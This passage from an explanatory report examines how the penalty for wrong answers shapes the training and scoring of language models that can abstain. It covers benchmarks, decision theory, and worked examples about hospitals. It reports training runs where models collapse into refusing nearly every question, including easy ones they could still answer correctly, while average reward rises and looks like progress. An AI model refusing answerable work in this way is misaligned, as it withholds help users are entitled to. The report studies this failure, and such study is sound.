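The researchers found that this simple version made the agent abstain too much. They therefore raise p to a power between 0 and 1, which they call the "courage" factor, before subtracting it from 1. At their preferred value of 0.2, abstaining on the two questions earns about 0.04 and 0.28. Even on a question that the earlier agent never got right, abstaining earns only 0.45, for a λ of about 0.8. (These are the rewards before the batch adjustments described earlier.)

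They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with questions that require combining several facts from Wikipedia. The best version was first trained to imitate 5,000 examples of a stronger model searching, which prevented the collapse that the small fixed reward had caused. Without any credit for abstaining, this agent abstained on 1% of questions and got 55.2% of all questions right. With credit, it abstained on 19% and got 52.9% right, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 56% to 66%.

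To choose the courage factor, the researchers used a score they call RA-F1, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the accuracy of the answers given. It simplifies to

RA-F1 = 2 × (share correct)/(1 + coverage).

One more answer with probability p of being right adds an average of 2p to the numerator of RA-F1 and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score if p is above half the current score. The best agent scored 0.585, which implies a threshold of about 0.29 and a λ of 0.41. The researchers therefore chose their agent as if an error were less than half as bad as a correct answer is good, though they never say so. Since RA-F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold it implies can't exceed 50%, however dangerous the errors are.

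A different λ would have changed the paper's conclusions. The paper calls fixed rewards for abstaining a "blunt instrument", and agents trained with them look worse by RA-F1. But at λ = 3, the agent with a fixed abstention reward of 0.8 scores 2.7 per hundred questions, with 42.6% right and 13.3% wrong, while the agent with the paper's preferred courage factor scores −31. Among the agents that had first imitated the stronger model, only those with fixed rewards of 0.6 and 0.8 score above zero at λ = 3.

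The paper also warns about fairness. Language models tend to know less about minority cultures and less widely spoken languages, so a reward based on ability could teach an agent to refuse questions about them especially often.

*MASH* (Gul, Cardie and Goyal, 2025) penalizes each search the model makes instead of each wrong answer. If the penalty is large enough, a model should search only when it doesn't know the answer, so the developer can treat a search as an abstention. The size of the penalty determines how cautious the model is, but it doesn't measure how much harm a wrong answer does.

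### Published scales and the reasons for them

Most published scales outside training are for comparing finished models. They still affect training because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, developers use scores to choose their data and algorithms. A scale that sets λ to 1 will favor methods that produce models suited to that value.

One common scale is the net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document describing the model's tests, Anthropic calls it a primary metric for honesty because it rewards a model for abstaining instead of guessing, which is true of any λ above zero. In the card, Anthropic applies it to its own set of hard questions and to two public benchmarks, and doesn't present it as a training reward. According to the online guide *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic also used the net score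 as the key metric for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

When Anthropic's testers encouraged the model to think longer, it gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score fell. The extra thinking would have counted as an improvement if they had measured only accuracy.

One of the two public benchmarks is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) presents its penalty for wrong guesses as a way to help people choose a model for a particular domain. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, uses the net score for all its subjects, which include health, law, business and software. In a post about the original benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) explained that "factual information should never be made up", whereas a failed attempt at writing code can still be useful. This is a reason to penalize factual errors, but not a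 reason to set λ = 1. If a model should never make up a fact, the penalty for an invented fact ought to be larger than the credit for a correct answer.

| Scale | Correct / abstain / wrong | λ | t | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, training and scoring | 1 / 0 / −1 | 1 | 0.5 | Standard practice; best net score |
| Jha and colleagues, training | 1 / −0.25 to 0.3 / −1 | 0.6 to 1.9 | 0.38 to 0.65 | Fewer errors without a large loss of accuracy |
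| *To Answer or to Abstain*, training, before batch adjustments | 1 / 0 to 0.45 / 0 | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.45 | The model's success rate on each question; best RA-F1 |
| Anthropic, scoring | 1 / 0 / −1 | 1 | 0.5 | Abstaining should beat guessing |
| Artificial Analysis, scoring | 1 / 0 / −1 | 1 | 0.5 | Models should not invent facts |

None of these numbers comes from an estimate of what an error costs, and medicine doesn't get a higher penalty than other subjects. Jha and colleagues used different settings for medical questions and mathematics, but chose them based on how the models behaved.

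Older benchmarks follow the same pattern. Wei and colleagues describe their scoring as standard practice and cite the CRAG paper for it. Accounts of Med-HALT, an early test of medical hallucination, give its scale as 1 point for a correct answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. If a blank scores 0, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.2, well below the net score's threshold, even though the subject is medicine. The quarter-point deduction makes a blind guess among five options worth zero on average, which is a sensible aim for an exam but has nothing to do with harm to patients.

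OpenAI's guidelines, the Model Spec, rank abstaining below a correct answer and above a wrong one. Any penalty above zero fits that ranking, whether 0.001 or 10,000. Kalai and colleagues say the net score's 50% threshold isn't right for every use, though they consider it arguably better than the threshold of zero that plain accuracy implies.

As on SimpleQA, the choice of λ can change which model ranks first. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on AA-Omniscience with a net score of 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 ranked third with 46. The published rates imply that Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong, while Fable got 68% right and 22% wrong, so Fable would be ahead for any λ below about 0.5. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 11% for Carbon. At λ = 10, Argon would beat Carbon if it got more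 than about 40% of all questions right. A hospital could therefore easily pick the wrong model if it chose by net score.

The penalty is harder to see in some scales. Sebastian Raschka reports that version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the "non-hallucination rate". Of the questions a model fails to get right, this rate is the share on which it avoids a wrong answer. Take a model that gets 50 questions in 100 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. Turning one abstention into a wrong answer lowers the index by 0.1 points. Turning one into a correct answer raises it by only about 0.06, because the 20 errors are now a larger share of the questions it failed to get right. So λ is about 1.7 for this model, and it would be different for another.

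### Choosing among the trained models

Tuning needs a criterion, and any criterion that weighs right answers against wrong ones contains a penalty. A developer who gives up right answers to avoid wrong ones reveals a minimum value for λ, just as the lawyer does in choosing between two models.

Jha and colleagues' work on MATH shows how easily this goes unnoticed. In another version of their preparation, they taught Granite to say "I don't know" to a random 30% of questions. After reinforcement learning, it got 35% of the MATH problems right and 26% wrong. They point out that this halved the original model's errors and lowered accuracy by only about 10 points. But the version with no preparation got 66% right and 34% wrong. Anyone who prefers the cautious model to that one is giving up 31 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 8 wrong ones, so λ must be at least 3.9.

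Choosing the neutral reward over the positive one in Wei and colleagues' experiment implies a λ below 1.7. A developer who thinks errors in mathematics are worse than errors about facts could consistently make both choices. But a developer who hadn't written down the two numbers probably wouldn't notice that the choices need this explanation.

The best defense of tuning is that people may judge real outcomes better than abstract ratios. A pharmacist who can't say whether λ should be 5 or 20 may still have a firm view about which of two models makes worse mistakes when shown them side by side. Metric elicitation is based on this idea. But in the papers above, machine-learning researchers made the comparison, usually with a standard score and without a particular user in mind. They therefore decided how much weight to give harm without asking the people who would suffer it.

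A tuned setting also depends on the questions used for tuning. Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG, where their method did well. On MuSiQue, a harder set of multi-step questions, both of their models scored below zero at λ = 1, with and without retrieved documents. The models would have scored slightly higher by never answering.

The experiments support tuning the penalty used in training, since the same value can produce very different models, but not the penalty used to judge the results. Mohamadi and colleagues list the reward in deployment among their criteria for choosing λ, and calculating that reward requires deciding what an error costs there.

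A hospital whose pharmacists had settled on λ = 10 could therefore train models with several penalties and score them all at 10. With invented results for 100 test questions, the choice might look like this:

| λ in training | Right | Wrong | Score at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 4 | 30 |
| 20 | 62 | 2 | 42 |
| 40 | 45 | 1 | 35 |

The hospital would choose the model trained at λ = 20, although the hospital's own penalty is 10. But one more wrong answer from that model would cut its score to about 32 and put the last model ahead. At high penalties, a few errors can change which model scores highest, so the hospital would need thousands of test questions to choose with any confidence.

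## How accurate the penalty must be when stakes are uncertain or mixed

Calculating λ often produces a range. In the dosing example, λ was 10 with good pharmacy review and 50 when the pharmacy was short of staff, and court sanctions for invented citations gave values from 5 to 31. Such ranges are not a serious problem if a rough figure works nearly as well as an exact one. How well a rough figure works depends mostly on whether it is too high or too low.

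### The cost of using the wrong penalty

Suppose, as before, that the model's confidence is calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let λ* be the right penalty and t* its threshold, while the model actually uses the threshold t. An answer with probability p of being right is worth p − λ*(1 − p), which equals (p − t*)/(1 − t*). Adding this up over all the questions where p is above t gives an average value per question of

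((1 − t*)² − (t − t*)²)/(2(1 − t*)).

This is highest at t = t*, where it equals (1 − t*)/2. Dividing the shortfall by this maximum gives

share of achievable value lost = ((t − t*)/(1 − t*))².

If the right penalty is 9, the right threshold is 0.9, and the model can earn at most 0.05 points per question. Other penalties do worse:

| Penalty used | Threshold used | Value per question | Share of achievable value lost |
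|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 1,600% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 100% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0% |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.0375 | 25% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.0095 | 81% |

At λ = 4, the model answers twice as many questions as it should. The extra answers have 80% to 90% confidence, and their losses exactly cancel the gains from the other answers. At λ = 1, the model does far worse than one that never answers.

The asymmetry doesn't depend on the even spread, as long as the model's confidence is calibrated. When λ is too high, every answer the model gives is still worth giving, so at worst it gives none and gains nothing. When λ is too low, the model adds answers that lose points on average, and the total loss can be many times the benefit.

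The same formula can be written with penalties instead of thresholds, as ((λ − λ*)/(1 + λ))². If the right penalty is 9, anything from about 6.6 to 13.6 keeps at least 90% of the achievable value, so an estimate can be about a quarter too low or half too high. The dosing figures differ by more than that. A hospital that used 10 when the right penalty was 50 would lose about 13 times the achievable value, while one that used 50 when the right penalty was 10 would lose 62% of it.

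### How much depends on the assumptions

Assuming an even spread can exaggerate how accurate the penalty must be. The loss depends on how many questions have confidence levels between the right threshold and the one in use. In the earlier ten-question example, the model's confidence was always either 80% or 40%, so any λ between about 0.7 and 4 led to the same answers, and a mistake within that range caused no loss.

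A strong model may be practically certain of many answers. Suppose it is certain, and right, on half of the questions, and its confidence on the rest is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the right penalty is 9, using 4 loses about 5% of the achievable value, whereas it would lose all of it if confidence were spread evenly across every question. Using 1 loses 76%, but the model is still more useful than one that never answers.

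Erring on the high side is safe only if abstaining does little harm, and abstaining can be bad for a patient. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested models on 100 cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists. Following a model's advice carried a risk of severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, but doing nothing carried one in 37%. More than 80% of the models' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. A penalty high enough to silence these models would have left patients worse off if nobody else had stepped in. (A real abstention would probably do less harm than this, since a doctor who reads "I don't know" can still ask a specialist.)

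Including the cost of abstaining in λ, as in the dosing example with the $5 delay, deals with this in principle, but it can change the penalty a great deal. *UtilityBench*, a set of 15,000 questions with a separate error cost for each, deducts 2 points when a model refuses a question it had enough information to answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, where L ranges from 0.07 to 105 with a median of 2. On the standard scale, λ is therefore (L − 2)/3 for answerable questions. It is zero at the median L, where the model should always answer, and about 34 at the highest. If refusals cost nothing, these penalties would be 2 and 105. The ranking of the 20 models tested changed little for refusal costs between 0.5 and 4, but substantially from 16 upward.

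### Choosing one penalty when the right one is unknown

Suppose the hospital can't predict how well staffed the pharmacy will be, so it knows only that λ should be either 10 or 50. If it can assign probabilities to the two cases, it should use the probability-weighted average penalty, which is 30 if they are equally likely. The average is the right choice because each extra point of penalty lowers the expected value of an answer by the same amount.

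If the hospital can't, it could plan for the worst case. In *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs*, Wang and Tang (2012) looked for the classifier with the smallest worst-case cost over several possible tables of error costs. They point out that if one table has the highest cost for every kind of error, one can simply use that table. For the hospital, this means setting λ to 50.

Regret is how much less value a λ gives than the best λ for the same circumstances. Another rule, minimax regret, picks the λ with the smallest maximum regret. If confidence is evenly spread, that λ satisfies 1 + λ = √(11 × 51), so it is about 23. The table gives the results per 1,000 questions, measured in correct answers.

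| Penalty used | Value if 10 is right | Value if 50 is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.5 | −119.8 | 129.6 |
| 23 | 32.1 | −2.6 | 13.3 |
| 30 | 26.5 | 5.7 | 18.9 |
| 50 | 17.5 | 9.8 | 28.0 |
| Never answer | 0 | 0 | 45.5 |

The minimax-regret penalty does slight net harm if the true penalty is 50. A hospital that won't risk this needs a λ of at least 24.5, because when the model's confidence is evenly spread, it does no worse than never answering as long as 1 + λ is at least half its true value.

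*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) gives a further reason to prefer regret. In energy planning, the amount of generating capacity that the worst-case rule recommends can depend heavily on the unrelated price of hydrogen infrastructure. Similarly, a staff shortage may harm patients however the model behaves. That harm would make the shortage look like the worst case whatever λ the hospital chose, but it cancels out when regret is calculated because it is the same for every λ.

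These comparisons require a point to be worth the same in both cases. Wang and Tang criticize an earlier method that always rescales one of the two error costs to 1, because this prevents total costs from being compared across tables. The standard scale for λ has the same weakness. In the dosing example, a correct answer saves $10 of a nurse's time however many pharmacists are on duty, so the table is fair. If nurses' time were worth more during a shortage, the hospital would have to compare dollars instead of points.

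### Comparing systems over a range of penalties

As with decision curve analysis, a hospital that is choosing between finished systems may not need to settle on a λ at all. Cost curves, which Chris Drummond and Robert Holte developed for classifiers, plot a system's expected cost over a range of cost settings. For a language model, the equivalent is a graph of

share right − λ × share wrong,

which is a straight line for each system. The highest line at any λ belongs to the best system for that penalty, and a line below zero belongs to a system that does worse than silence.

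An experiment by Kalai and colleagues shows that such a comparison can require little precision. They had Gemini 3 Pro answer each SimpleQA question twice, judge whether its two answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. The questions did not mention any penalty. The published scores imply that this check reduced right answers from 71% to 61% and wrong ones from 28% to 9%. The checked version therefore scores higher when λ is above about 0.5, and its score falls below zero when λ is above about 7. A user who knows only that λ is between 1 and 5 can still choose the checked version, and one who is sure it is above 10 can reject both. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 also scored higher with the check at λ = 1, but their checked scores fell below zero at lower penalties, between about 1.7 and 3 depending on the model.

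Zhang and Hu (2013), in *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem*, object that cost curves don't suit problems with more than two classes. This matters less for abstaining language models, because the standard scale leaves only one number to vary. Their own method, meant for cases where the costs are unknown, sets the thresholds for rejecting inputs so that the system's decisions give as much information as possible about the true classes. This favors rare classes, but rare kinds of questions aren't necessarily dangerous, so the method can't replace even a rough estimate of harm.

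### When one system faces different stakes

So far, every question has had the same λ, whether or not its value was known. But a medical model may answer questions about both visiting hours and drug doses. Suppose 90% of its questions have λ = 1 and 10% have λ = 91, for an average of 10. Suppose also that its confidence is spread evenly within each group and that a correct answer is worth the same in both.

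| Thresholds | Questions answered | Value per question |
|---|---|---|
| One for all, based on λ = 10 | 9% | 0.045 |
| One for all, based on λ = 1 | 50% | −0.875 |
| Separate, based on λ = 1 and λ = 91 | 45% | about 0.225 |

The average penalty is the best choice if the model must use a single threshold, but it yields only a fifth of what separate thresholds yield. The model withholds many useful answers about visiting hours because questions about doses are risky. So a single penalty for "medicine", even a correctly calculated one, can waste most of a model's usefulness.

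Almost all of the 0.225 comes from the low-stakes questions. At λ = 91, the model answers so few high-stakes questions that they add only about 0.0005. The hospital could therefore send every high-stakes question to a pharmacist and lose almost nothing, so it only needs to tell the two groups apart, not to know whether the high-stakes penalty is 91 or 200.

The hospital has to label the questions reliably, though. If it mislabels one in five of the high-stakes questions as low-stakes, the model applies a threshold of 0.5 to those questions and answers half of them, and the value per question falls from 0.225 to about 0.005. The hospital can recover much of the loss by adjusting the penalty to allow for the mistakes. The questions labeled low-stakes now have an average λ of about 3, and using that penalty for the whole group raises the value to about 0.12. This is about half of what perfect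 labels would achieve, but more than twice the value of a single threshold.

### Severity labels for questions and for errors

*UtilityBench* shows how a developer could label questions on a large scale. The researchers gave language models groups of four questions and asked which question in each group would lead to the most harm if someone relied on a wrong answer, and which would lead to the least. They then combined the choices from many overlapping groups into one harm score per question.

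Such comparisons determine only the ratios between costs, for example that an error on one question is ten times as bad as an error on another. To get actual penalties, the researchers set the median cost to 2, citing research in which people weighed losses about twice as heavily as gains. They could as easily have chosen 1 or 20, which would have scaled every other cost in proportion. A hospital that had already worked out λ for one kind of question could use that value to set the scale instead.

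With these costs, a more accurate model didn't always get a better score. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions and GPT-5 only 61%, but GPT-5 did slightly better on a cost-weighted score from 0 to 1 (0.735 against 0.730). Half of the benchmark's questions can't be answered properly because they contain a contradiction or leave out necessary information. GPT-5 refused 80% of these and GPT-5.6 Sol 62%, so the result may depend more on how often each model refused than on how serious its errors were.

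A label on the question also leaves out how bad a particular wrong answer is. Suppose a tenfold overdose costs $1,000 on average after pharmacy review, a slightly early dose costs nothing, and a correct answer saves $10. If one in ten of a model's errors is an overdose and the rest are early doses, its average error costs $100 and λ is 10. If a second model has the same error rate but three in ten of its errors are overdoses, its average error costs $300 and λ is 30. The right penalty for a question therefore depends partly on the model that answers it.

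Several recent projects grade individual errors. Wu and colleagues had physicians rate 4,249 possible actions, then weighted mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. They chose these weights because slightly changing them left the ranking of models stable. This makes the ranking more trustworthy, but it isn't evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians sorted harmful recommendations into five classes, from no harm to death, so that the researchers could check which classes models were most likely to repeat.

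*Validate Your Authority* (2026) tests whether models can tell how a later court treated an earlier case. It rates treatments from 1 (a neutral citation) to 5 (the case was invalidated) and measures a model's average error on that scale. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was off by about 0.4 points. Average error is more informative than plain accuracy, but it counts only the size of a mistake, so telling a lawyer that an invalidated case is still good law counts the same as the opposite mistake. The first could lose the client's case, while the second might take only an hour of checking.

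Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, graded the answers of 21 models on a nine-grade scale from 0, for a correct answer, to 4, for a confident invention. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 58.6%, but DeepSeek's more serious errors were more often at the extreme end of the scale. The grades measure how false an answer is, not how much harm it does, so an invented film award could get a 4 and a small mistake in a dose a 1. Merging the nine grades into five also changed the ranking of models so much that the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original.

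### Whether models can judge the stakes

Labels would be unnecessary if models could judge for themselves how much an error matters. This would help users, who rarely state a confidence threshold in their questions, as Kalai and colleagues note. The researchers suggest that tests with unstated scoring rules could measure this ability, provided the scores suit each question's context. But they add that assessing different harms is challenging, and their own experiments don't attempt it.

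Models rank questions fairly well when they compare them side by side. In *UtilityBench*, 25 graduate students compared 1,500 of the questions in the same way, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the models' ranking. The two rankings also tended to agree on questions from the same source, so the agreement didn't come only from differences between broad topics, such as medicine and trivia. The students weren't clinicians or lawyers, however, so this doesn't show that experts would agree with the models.

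Judging a single question seems to be harder. The same researchers told four models to consider the risk of each question before answering. This raised the cost-weighted score by 0.14 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and by 0.10 for MiMo V2.5, but hardly at all for Qwen3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna. A simple hint about refusing worked better for three of the four models.

Models can also react to the stakes when they shouldn't. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *ContextAdapt*, gave 12 models professional dilemmas about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality, in low-stakes and high-stakes versions. They wrote the versions so that the same professional rule applied to both, but changing the stakes still changed the models' behavior by an average of 10.3 points. Naming the profession or changing the model's role had little effect. The dilemmas didn't involve wrong facts, so this is only indirect evidence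 about λ, but it suggests that models respond to the stakes without reliably responding in the right way.

Language models may also rank errors differently from people. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) reports that people scored errors about color 20 points lower than errors about age, while GPT-4o, now an old model, scored the two about the same.

For now, labeling kinds of questions in advance is probably safer than relying on a model's judgment during a conversation. In *UtilityBench*, the models' ranking came closer to the students' as the researchers combined more judgments, and combining judgments is easier to do beforehand. Clinicians could then focus on checking the questions the models had marked as low-stakes, since mislabeling a dosing question that way caused nearly all the damage in the mixed example.

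## Whether training on a fixed penalty produces the intended caution

A hospital that sets a penalty of λ = 10 wants a model that answers when it is more than 91% sure and abstains otherwise. The training algorithm compares responses with each other and makes the better-scoring ones more likely, without calculating that threshold. In experiments, this has produced roughly the intended caution at penalties up to about 5 or 10. It has also produced models that abstain on every question, usually at higher penalties but sometimes at λ = 1 or below.

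### How the penalty enters an update

Most of these experiments use group-relative reinforcement learning, which repeats four steps:

1. Sample several responses to the same question, often eight.
2. Give each response its reward.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each response's reward. The result is the response's advantage.
4. Make responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

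Suppose a model gives six right answers and two wrong ones, and is rewarded on the scale that Terven and colleagues use, which gives 1 − t for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t for a wrong answer, where t is the threshold. At t = 0.5, right answers earn 0.5 and wrong ones −0.5. The average is 0.25, so the advantages are +0.25 and −0.75. At t = 0.9, the rewards are 0.1 and −0.9 and the average is −0.15, so the advantages are the same. Raising the threshold lowered the reward for every answer by 0.4, and subtracting the average cancelled the change. Terven and colleagues point out that, on this scale, the cost of an error affects the update only if the group contains both answers and abstentions.

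Now suppose the model abstains once and gives five right answers and two wrong ones:

| Response | Advantage at t = 0.5 (λ = 1) | Advantage at t = 0.9 (λ = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +0.31 | +0.26 |
| Wrong answer | −0.69 | −0.74 |
| Abstention | −0.19 | +0.16 |

Five of the seven answers (71%) are right. That is above the lower threshold and below the higher one, so training discourages abstaining at λ = 1 and encourages it at λ = 9, as intended.

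A model that rarely abstains learns little about the penalty, because few of its groups of sampled responses contain an abstention. If 5% of its responses are abstentions, a group of eight has about a one-in-three chance of containing one, and a group of four has less than a one-in-five chance. One of Jha and colleagues' models had this problem in mathematics. Larger groups might help, but when Terven and colleagues compared groups of four and eight, the difference varied too much between runs to establish a benefit.

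The scale of 1, 0 and −λ is the other scale multiplied by 1 + λ, so it makes the same decision best, but its rewards span 1 + λ points instead of 1. With six right answers and two wrong ones, the advantages are +0.5 and −1.5 at λ = 1, and +2.5 and −7.5 at λ = 9. Their ratio is the same, but the update is five times as large. Raising λ on this scale can therefore act like raising the learning rate. Mohamadi and colleagues used this scale with the same training settings for every penalty above zero, so their runs differed in reward size as well as in the threshold. On their logic puzzles, they capped large updates and used an optimizer that adapts its step size, which should have reduced the effect of reward size.

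Dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation makes the two scales equivalent again, but it can erase the penalty, as in the earlier group of four wrong answers and four abstentions. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* shows that this also happens when a model has almost stopped answering. When seven of eight responses are abstentions, the remaining answer has an advantage after the division of about +2.6 if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, whatever λ is. Training then encourages answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, as if λ were 1. At λ = 9, it would encourage answers with a 60% or 80% chance of being right, which the penalty was supposed to prevent.

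When answers are common, the same penalty λ discourages these doubtful answers. The two effects balance at roughly one answer per group, so how often the model answers such questions depends on the group size, not λ. The researchers trained a small decision layer on top of a frozen language model at penalties of 1, 4 and 9, and the effect on rare answers was the same at each penalty.

### How abstention can take over

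Groups that mix answers with abstentions can also push a model towards abstaining. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained two models at λ = 1 on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Early in training, most of the mixed groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, abstaining always has a positive advantage and there is no right answer to reinforce. With batches of 64 questions, one model soon abstained on every question. Every response then earned the same reward, so the rewards no longer favoured any response over another.

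With Gao and colleagues' main settings, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 11.9% of questions correctly and 5.1% incorrectly, and abstained on 83.0%. The same model trained without a penalty for wrong answers (λ = 0) got 37.0% right. Their remedy gives credit for abstaining only if none of the sampled responses to a question is right, and at first it scores half of the questions on accuracy alone. This raised Qwen's right answers to 26.3%, but its wrong answers rose to 24.2%, so its score at λ = 1 (right answers minus wrong answers) fell from 6.8 to 2.1 per hundred questions. The remedy raised a Llama model's score from 23.4 to 26.0. However, the remedy's rewards depend on what the model can answer, and no longer on the cost of an error.

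*TIAR* (2026) changes the reward for abstaining without moving the threshold. It estimates p, the chance of being right, from the answers in the group, and bases the reward on the loss that abstaining avoids minus the gain it gives up. At λ = 1, abstaining earns 1 − 2p and answering earns 2p − 1 on average. Abstaining is still better only when p is below 0.5, but the gap between the two options doubles.

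A model may stop answering questions that it can still answer correctly. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mix of easy and hard factual questions. The researchers restricted the start of each response to either answering or refusing, so they could measure the exact probability of answering. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right.

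The median stayed at 1.000 when the training was repeated without the reward signal from the hard questions. So the model had learned to refuse hard questions and applied the same habit to easy ones.

Such a model recovers slowly because it gives too few answers for training to reinforce. Developers often add a term that pulls a model back towards its original behavior, but the paper proves that this pull also fades as the probability of answering approaches zero. A larger, 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly and answered nothing for about 6,000 steps before it began to answer easy questions again. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had not recovered after 8,000 steps.

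This kind of collapse requires a training set on which answering everything would lose points on average. The model must get fewer than half of the questions right at λ = 1, or fewer than 95% at λ = 20, and most models score below 95% on most difficult material. The researchers built their training mix so that answering everything would lose points, and they haven't tested models that can refuse in their own words. But developers can easily miss the problem if they don't also watch coverage, because the average reward rises from a negative number to zero as the model stops answering, which looks like progress on the training curve.

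### Puzzles, mathematics and medicine

Mohamadi and colleagues ran the fullest test of fixed penalties. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 of their truth-teller puzzles, each with five to seven people, at wrong-answer penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20.

At a penalty of λ = 0, the model got about 84% of the test puzzles right. At λ = 1, it got 77.5% right and abstained on 19.5%. The models trained at penalties from 1 to 5 mostly abstained on hard puzzles, but on only about 5% to 10% of easy ones.

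At λ = 10, training nearly failed. Abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300, while abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. The paper reports the accuracy of this model's answers as over 99% in the text but 90% in a chart caption. The higher figure is more plausible because the model earned 0.559 points per puzzle when the researchers scored it with λ = 20, and a score above zero at that penalty requires more than 95% of answers to be right.

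The model trained at λ = 20 abstained on every puzzle. This can't have been the best policy at that penalty, since it earns 0 and the model trained at λ = 10 earns 0.559. Training may have ended too soon. The run lasted 312 steps, and at step 80 the λ = 10 model would have looked almost as bad.

The response limit probably made things worse. The researchers cut responses off at 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and an unfinished or unreadable response lost 1.5λ points, or 30 points at λ = 20. At first, the model hit the limit on about a quarter of the easy puzzles. Even if it had answered all the others correctly, it would have lost an average of 6.75 points per easy puzzle, so abstaining was safer until it learned to write shorter responses.

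Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, and Qwen3-1.7B on 25,600 questions from MedMCQA, the medical exam set described earlier.

| λ | t | MATH: right / wrong / abstained | Medical: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% / 11.4% / 0.1% | 50.1% / 49.9% / 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% / 6.3% / 6.1% | 31.9% / 21.9% / 46.2% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% / 6.1% / 8.2% | 15.9% / 5.2% / 78.9% |
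| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% / 5.2% / 13.0% | 6.3% / 0.9% / 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% / 2.8% / 34.4% | abstained on 99.6% |

On MATH, raising the penalty λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but it also reduced right answers by about 26 per hundred problems. The tradeoff was far worse on the medical questions because the model was much less able to answer them. At λ = 5, it gave only six right answers per hundred questions.

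Abstaining on nearly all the medical questions at λ = 10 was more reasonable than abstaining on the puzzles at λ = 20. The medical model trained at λ = 5 got 87% of its answers right, which is below the 91% needed to break even at λ = 10, so it would score about −3 per hundred questions at that penalty. A perfectly selective model could still have answered the few questions it was surest of, but it would have gained very little.

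To see whether each penalty produced the best model for its own cost regime, the researchers scored every MATH model under every penalty. The table gives points per hundred problems:

| Trained at | Scored at λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 89.0 | 78.1 | 67.1 | 34.4 | −20.2 |
| λ = 1 | 88.3 | 81.8 | 75.3 | 55.8 | 23.3 |
| λ = 2 | 86.8 | 80.9 | 74.9 | 57.1 | 27.3 |
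| λ = 5 | 84.1 | 78.5 | 72.9 | 56.1 | 28.2 |
| λ = 10 | 64.0 | 61.5 | 59.1 | 51.6 | 39.2 |

The model trained at the scoring penalty won at 0, 1 and 10. At 2 and 5, the model trained at the next lower penalty won by a point or less, which could be chance. The model trained at λ = 1 was never more than 1.3 points behind the best for penalties from 0 to 5, but it was 16 points behind at λ = 10. One model could therefore serve homework help and moderately costly uses, but a hospital with λ = 10 would need its own. (The researchers chose when to stop each run using the same 2,538 problems, so all the scores may be slightly too high.)

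### Where the cut-off lies

Every model in the MATH and medical results that still gave a useful number of answers was more accurate than its threshold required. On MATH, for example, 93% of the answers were right at a threshold of 50%, and 96% at a threshold of 91%. This high accuracy doesn't show that the models stopped answering at the right point. A model that should answer only above 70% confidence but actually answers above 50% will still get 75% of its answers right if its confidence is spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

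Accuracy below the threshold is more informative, because it means that some of the answers had too low a chance of being right. In one comparison, Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with a fixed λ of 3, although the prompts stated various thresholds. When the prompt stated the matching threshold of 75%, the trained model answered 47.5% of a set of 200 trivia questions, and the automatic grader accepted 67.7% of those answers. Before training, the model had answered 78% and got 56% of those right. Training had made it more cautious, but not cautious enough, at least by that grader's count. Each training run used only 504 questions, so longer training might have made the model cautious enough.

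Comparing models trained at neighboring penalties gives a better idea of the cut-off. An ideal model trained at λ = 5 would give all the answers that an ideal λ = 10 model gives, plus those with a chance of being right between 83% and 91%. The accuracy of these extra answers should therefore fall in that range. It can be estimated by subtracting one model's right and wrong answers from the other's:

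| Change in λ | Ideal accuracy of the extra answers | MATH | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
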